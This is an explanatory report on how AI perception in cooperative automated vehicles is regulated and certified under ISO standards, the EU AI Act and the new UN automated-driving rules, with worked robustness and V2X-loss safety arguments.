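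ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering a partner's data, but it leaves the work to the car maker, who does not control the partner. Within a supply chain, ISO 26262 handles this problem by having the car maker and the supplier agree on who does which safety task. The car maker has no such agreement with the manufacturer of a city's roadside unit that its cars drive past, and does not know how often the unit's detector misses pedestrians at dusk or whether it was trained on the same images as the car's detector. Without both facts, nobody can calculate how often the two detectors will miss the same person.

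### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but sets no numerical threshold. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interaction with other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires protection against manipulated training data and deceptive inputs.

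Article 15 applies only indirectly to vehicles that need type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The Act leaves these vehicles to the existing vehicle regulations, but the European Commission must take requirements such as those of Article 15 into account when it writes new rules on AI under those regulations. Wijbenga and colleagues describe this link, but they also write that automotive AI in the high-risk category must comply with the Act's requirements. This overstates the maker's present duties, because the obligation falls on the Commission.

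The AI Act may treat roadside units differently from cars, because its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. If a roadside pedestrian detector counts as such a component, Article 15 applies directly to the detector but only indirectly to a car that brakes in response to its messages.

Several UN vehicle regulations already in force do not mention AI, including those on cybersecurity (No. 155), software updates (No. 156) and automated lane keeping (No. 157). According to Wijbenga and colleagues, a manufacturer must identify the systems that an update could affect, but does not have to analyse how the update might change a neural network's behaviour.

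The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out type approval for fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The list of uses mentions outside equipment only for valet parking, where the system may rely on the car park's markers or sensors. A car park is an unusually easy case for cooperation because the authority can examine the car together with the exact car park sensors it will use.

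### The UN regulation and its status

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum held two votes because the rules come under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the 1958 agreement allows a vehicle approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, provides no such mutual recognition.

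The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. Thirteen objections would block it if there are 62 members, as The Korea Herald reports. The secretary of the responsible working party also expected it to enter into force in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly one month after the June vote, which conflicts with the official notification.

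In a proposal on UN vehicle rules, the European Commission (2025) explains that EU law incorporates UN regulations either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to EU legislation. Entry into force alone will therefore not determine a UN regulation's status in EU law.

According to UN News, the rules require a maker to run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, record safety-relevant data and monitor performance after sale. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but the rules set no single score it has to reach. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

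This approach suits AI, whose possible failures are too varied for a fixed list of tests, but it gives the authorities a lot of discretion. One authority might accept a simulated fog test that another would reject, and mutual recognition would then extend the more lenient decision to every member country that applies the regulation. A guidance document is meant to make the authorities' decisions more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft from spring 2026 that still needed restructuring before a meeting in September.

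As far as published summaries show, the rules do not require cooperation. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the regulation as technology neutral. ERTICO, a transport association, argues in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* that continuous monitoring, software updates and event reporting show the need for reliable V2X links. Those links would carry data about the vehicle's performance, which is a different use from braking in response to a partner's detections.

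### Five kinds of evidence

Road tests alone cannot prove that an automated vehicle is safe. If the target is at most one fatal crash in 10 million hours, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a fatal crash to support it with 95% confidence. That would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. The UN's New Assessment/Test Method therefore combines five kinds of evidence.

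Simulation lets the maker repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times while changing the pedestrian's speed, the light or the moment the radio link fails. The maker also has to show that the simulator is credible, for example by running the same braking manoeuvre in the simulator and on a track and comparing the stopping distances. For a cooperative vehicle, the comparison has to include the radio link, because a simulator that models only isolated message losses could match the stopping distances and still produce wrong results for V2X.

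Track tests put the real vehicle, including its brakes and sensors, through a small number of planned situations, such as a dummy pedestrian emerging from behind a parked truck. However, the manufacturer knows these situations in advance. Road tests add unplanned situations, local signs and local driving habits, but the worst cases rarely occur during testing.

In an audit, independent assessors examine how the maker designed the system, chose its tests and handled the failures it found. An audit is the only one of the five that can reveal a test the maker should have run but did not. In-service monitoring continues after sale and can show whether the assumptions behind the approval were right. For cooperative driving, the stored data would have to include the messages the car received as well as its own detections.

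The assessment also covers the vehicle's fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the rules by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a "mitigated risk condition" that the vehicle must reach by itself if no user takes over when asked. A track test with one car can show that it stops safely, but not what happens when hundreds of cars stop on the same evening, as they did in San Francisco.

### A robustness argument, step by step

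Schnitzer and colleagues show how a maker can turn a vague worry about AI into requirements that an auditor can check. Their example comes from a driverless regional train. A neural network examines each camera image and marks the pixels that belong to the track. The worry is "lack of robustness", which they divide into deliberate attacks and natural variation, and then into three goals:

1. There is a sound argument that attacks are not relevant for this use.
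2. The detector is robust enough under the difficult conditions listed in the operational design domain.
3. A search for further weaknesses has found none.

They do not test the detector against attacks, arguing that the project's risk analysis rated a specially designed attack image as very unlikely and that researchers doubt the benefit of training against such images. The requirement is a written argument approved by experts in safety, AI and railways. This argument would be hard to defend for a car that receives V2X data, because an attacker no longer has to alter the camera image. A single compromised partner can insert a ghost vehicle with a correctly signed message.

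For natural variation, they list sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. Each condition i gets its own dataset Dᵢ and its own threshold vᵢ:

performance(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

The performance measure is the mean IoU between the marked pixels and the true track. Experts set each threshold in advance according to how likely and how serious the condition is. Each condition has to pass separately, so a good result in rain cannot make up for a bad one in fog. But a mean can hide failures within a condition. If the detector reaches an IoU of 0.90 on 95 images and misses the track completely in the other five, the mean is 0.855, which passes a threshold of 0.85.

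Most of the test images are real photographs altered by software, so the argument also needs evidence that the altered images are realistic. Schnitzer and colleagues require the detector's performance on real and artificial images to differ by no more than a set amount. Similar scores could be a coincidence, so they also compare which neurons activate in the network. If the patterns differ too much, the artificial images are suspect. Both checks require some real images of the condition, but artificial images are used because real ones are often scarce.

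The third goal is the hardest to test. It again requires a minimum score, but on a dataset of difficult cases that the search produced. A superficial search produces easy cases and therefore a good score, so an auditor has to judge the search as well as its result.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave all the thresholds as symbols and report no test results for the detector. They also note that addressing AI-specific concerns does not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. Their method organizes the evidence, but a separate analysis is needed to connect a missed track or pedestrian to an accident.

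### A cooperative claim

The same procedure can be applied to the claim that loss of V2X never raises collision risk above that of the vehicle alone. "Alone" should mean a car that never had V2X on this journey and set its speed accordingly.

In the parked truck example, a car without V2X has to pass the truck at about 15 km/h to be able to stop for a pedestrian who steps out. A car with V2X approaches at 50 km/h because the roadside unit reports that nobody is there. If the messages stop and the car waits one second before it treats the unit as lost, it travels 14 metres in that second and needs another 15 metres to brake to 15 km/h at 6 m/s². So if the last message arrives when the car is less than 29 metres from the truck, the car will pass the truck faster than it would have without V2X.

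Read literally, the claim allows the car to use V2X as an extra warning, but hardly ever as a reason to drive faster. The one exception is when nobody is close enough to reach the car's path in time. At 50 km/h the car travels the last 29 metres in 2.1 seconds, and a person running at 3 metres per second covers 6.3 metres in that time. If the last message shows nobody within 6.3 metres of the car's path, and the roadside unit has a view of the whole area, the car can safely continue past the truck. Its safety then depends on the roadside detector being right.

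A maker might prefer a weaker claim about average risk. Suppose cooperation halves the collision risk while the link works, but losing the link during an approach makes that approach three times as dangerous as driving alone. The average risk stays below that of driving alone if fewer than 20% of approaches lose the link. Such a claim would permit the extra speed, but it would leave people on the road in greater danger when the link fails.

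The stronger claim would need at least this evidence:

| Sub-claim | Testable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices the loss in time | It stops relying on the partner within one second of the last valid message | Tests that cut the link, including long gaps and wrong clocks |
| The car's own detections do not suffer | It detects every road user that it would have detected without V2X | Recordings replayed with and without partner data |
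| Its speed is never too high for the loss | It can slow down in time wherever the loss occurs, unless the exception applies | Simulation with the loss at every point of the approach, checked on a track |
| The change of mode creates no new danger | Following vehicles can brake safely even if all lose the link together | Simulation and track tests with several vehicles |
| A partial loss is no worse than a complete one | The same limits hold for late and intermittent messages | Simulation with radio losses measured on real roads |
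| The list of conditions is adequate | Auditors accept the search for further ones | Audit and in-service monitoring |

Comparing collision risk also requires many runs. Suppose the car alone collides in 1% of difficult simulated scenarios, and the maker wants to rule out an increase of half a percentage point. With the usual statistical margins, this takes about 4,900 independent runs in each mode. Running both modes in identical traffic can reduce that number, but the roughly 19 routes in the published test of delay and pose error are far too few.

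Arguing that the link rarely fails would not support this claim, because someone with a radio jammer can cut the link at the worst moment. The claim also covers only missing data, so a car that satisfies every row of the table could still brake for a vehicle that does not exist but was reported by a working partner.

### What the research projects delivered

AITHENA studied trustworthy and explainable AI for connected and automated driving. Wijbenga and colleagues report that high-performing perception models lost significant accuracy in bad weather and when sensors were misaligned, but their summary gives no figures. They conclude that certification should require evidence from a defined set of adverse conditions, including sensor failures, as well as results on standard benchmarks.

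The project also found that a car can estimate the uncertainty of its own perception while driving, with little extra computing time. A planner could then slow the car when uncertainty rises, and a recorder could store the values for investigators. The estimate helps only if it is high when the detector is wrong, because otherwise the car would not slow down for an obstacle the detector missed.

A third result is a test method that places a real car in a simulated street. The car drives on a track while the simulator CARLA supplies the surrounding traffic, so colliding with that traffic damages nothing. Early tests, which used a simple driving function with conventional control formulas, showed that the car's real movements could be transferred to the simulation. Wireless communication caused delays in complex scenarios. For a V2X test, engineers would have to separate these from the delays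 they want to study.

AITHENA also produced model cards, which are standard data sheets that describe an AI model's training data, intended use, test results and known risks. The manufacturer of a roadside unit could use one to tell car makers how its detector performs at dusk. The standards do not require it to share this kind of information.

The related EU project SUNRISE developed a framework for choosing test scenarios and combining results from simulation and physical tests into a safety assessment. AI4CCAM, also funded by the EU, dealt with trustworthy AI, particularly predicting how pedestrians and cyclists behave. The French project PRISSMA worked on a platform for evaluating the AI in automated vehicles through simulated and physical tests.

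### Approving components or whole systems

The UN rules assess a vehicle's complete driving system. The driving tests support this approach well, since systems that detected vehicles with equal average precision (AP) had very different collision rates. A legal minimum for AP would also tie the law to one type of system design, and would make little sense for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

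But a test of the whole vehicle can miss a weak component. Suppose a detector often detects pedestrians late, but the car still passes because its planner keeps the speed low. A year later, an update makes the planner drive faster, and the late detections become dangerous although nobody has changed the detector. Testing the detector separately in darkness and fog would have revealed the weakness from the start. Component tests are also cheap enough to cover thousands of rare cases, and they show engineers what to repair.

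Cooperation makes it harder to rely on whole-system tests alone, because the system keeps changing. With 20 car models and 10 types of roadside unit, each in five software versions, there are 100 × 50 = 5,000 possible pairs of car and roadside unit. One new software version for one type of roadside unit adds another 100. Nobody could approve each pair separately, and real intersections involve more than two participants.

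One alternative is for each partner to guarantee a minimum performance. A roadside unit might have to detect 95% of pedestrians in its stated field of view, place them within half a metre and deliver the data within 200 milliseconds. An authority would test each unit against these limits. It would also test each car, first with a simulated partner that only just meets the limits and then with one that breaks them without warning. This would take 150 approvals instead of 5,000. The guarantee would also have to cover shared causes of failure, because a car and a roadside unit can each detect 95% of pedestrians and still miss the same 5%.
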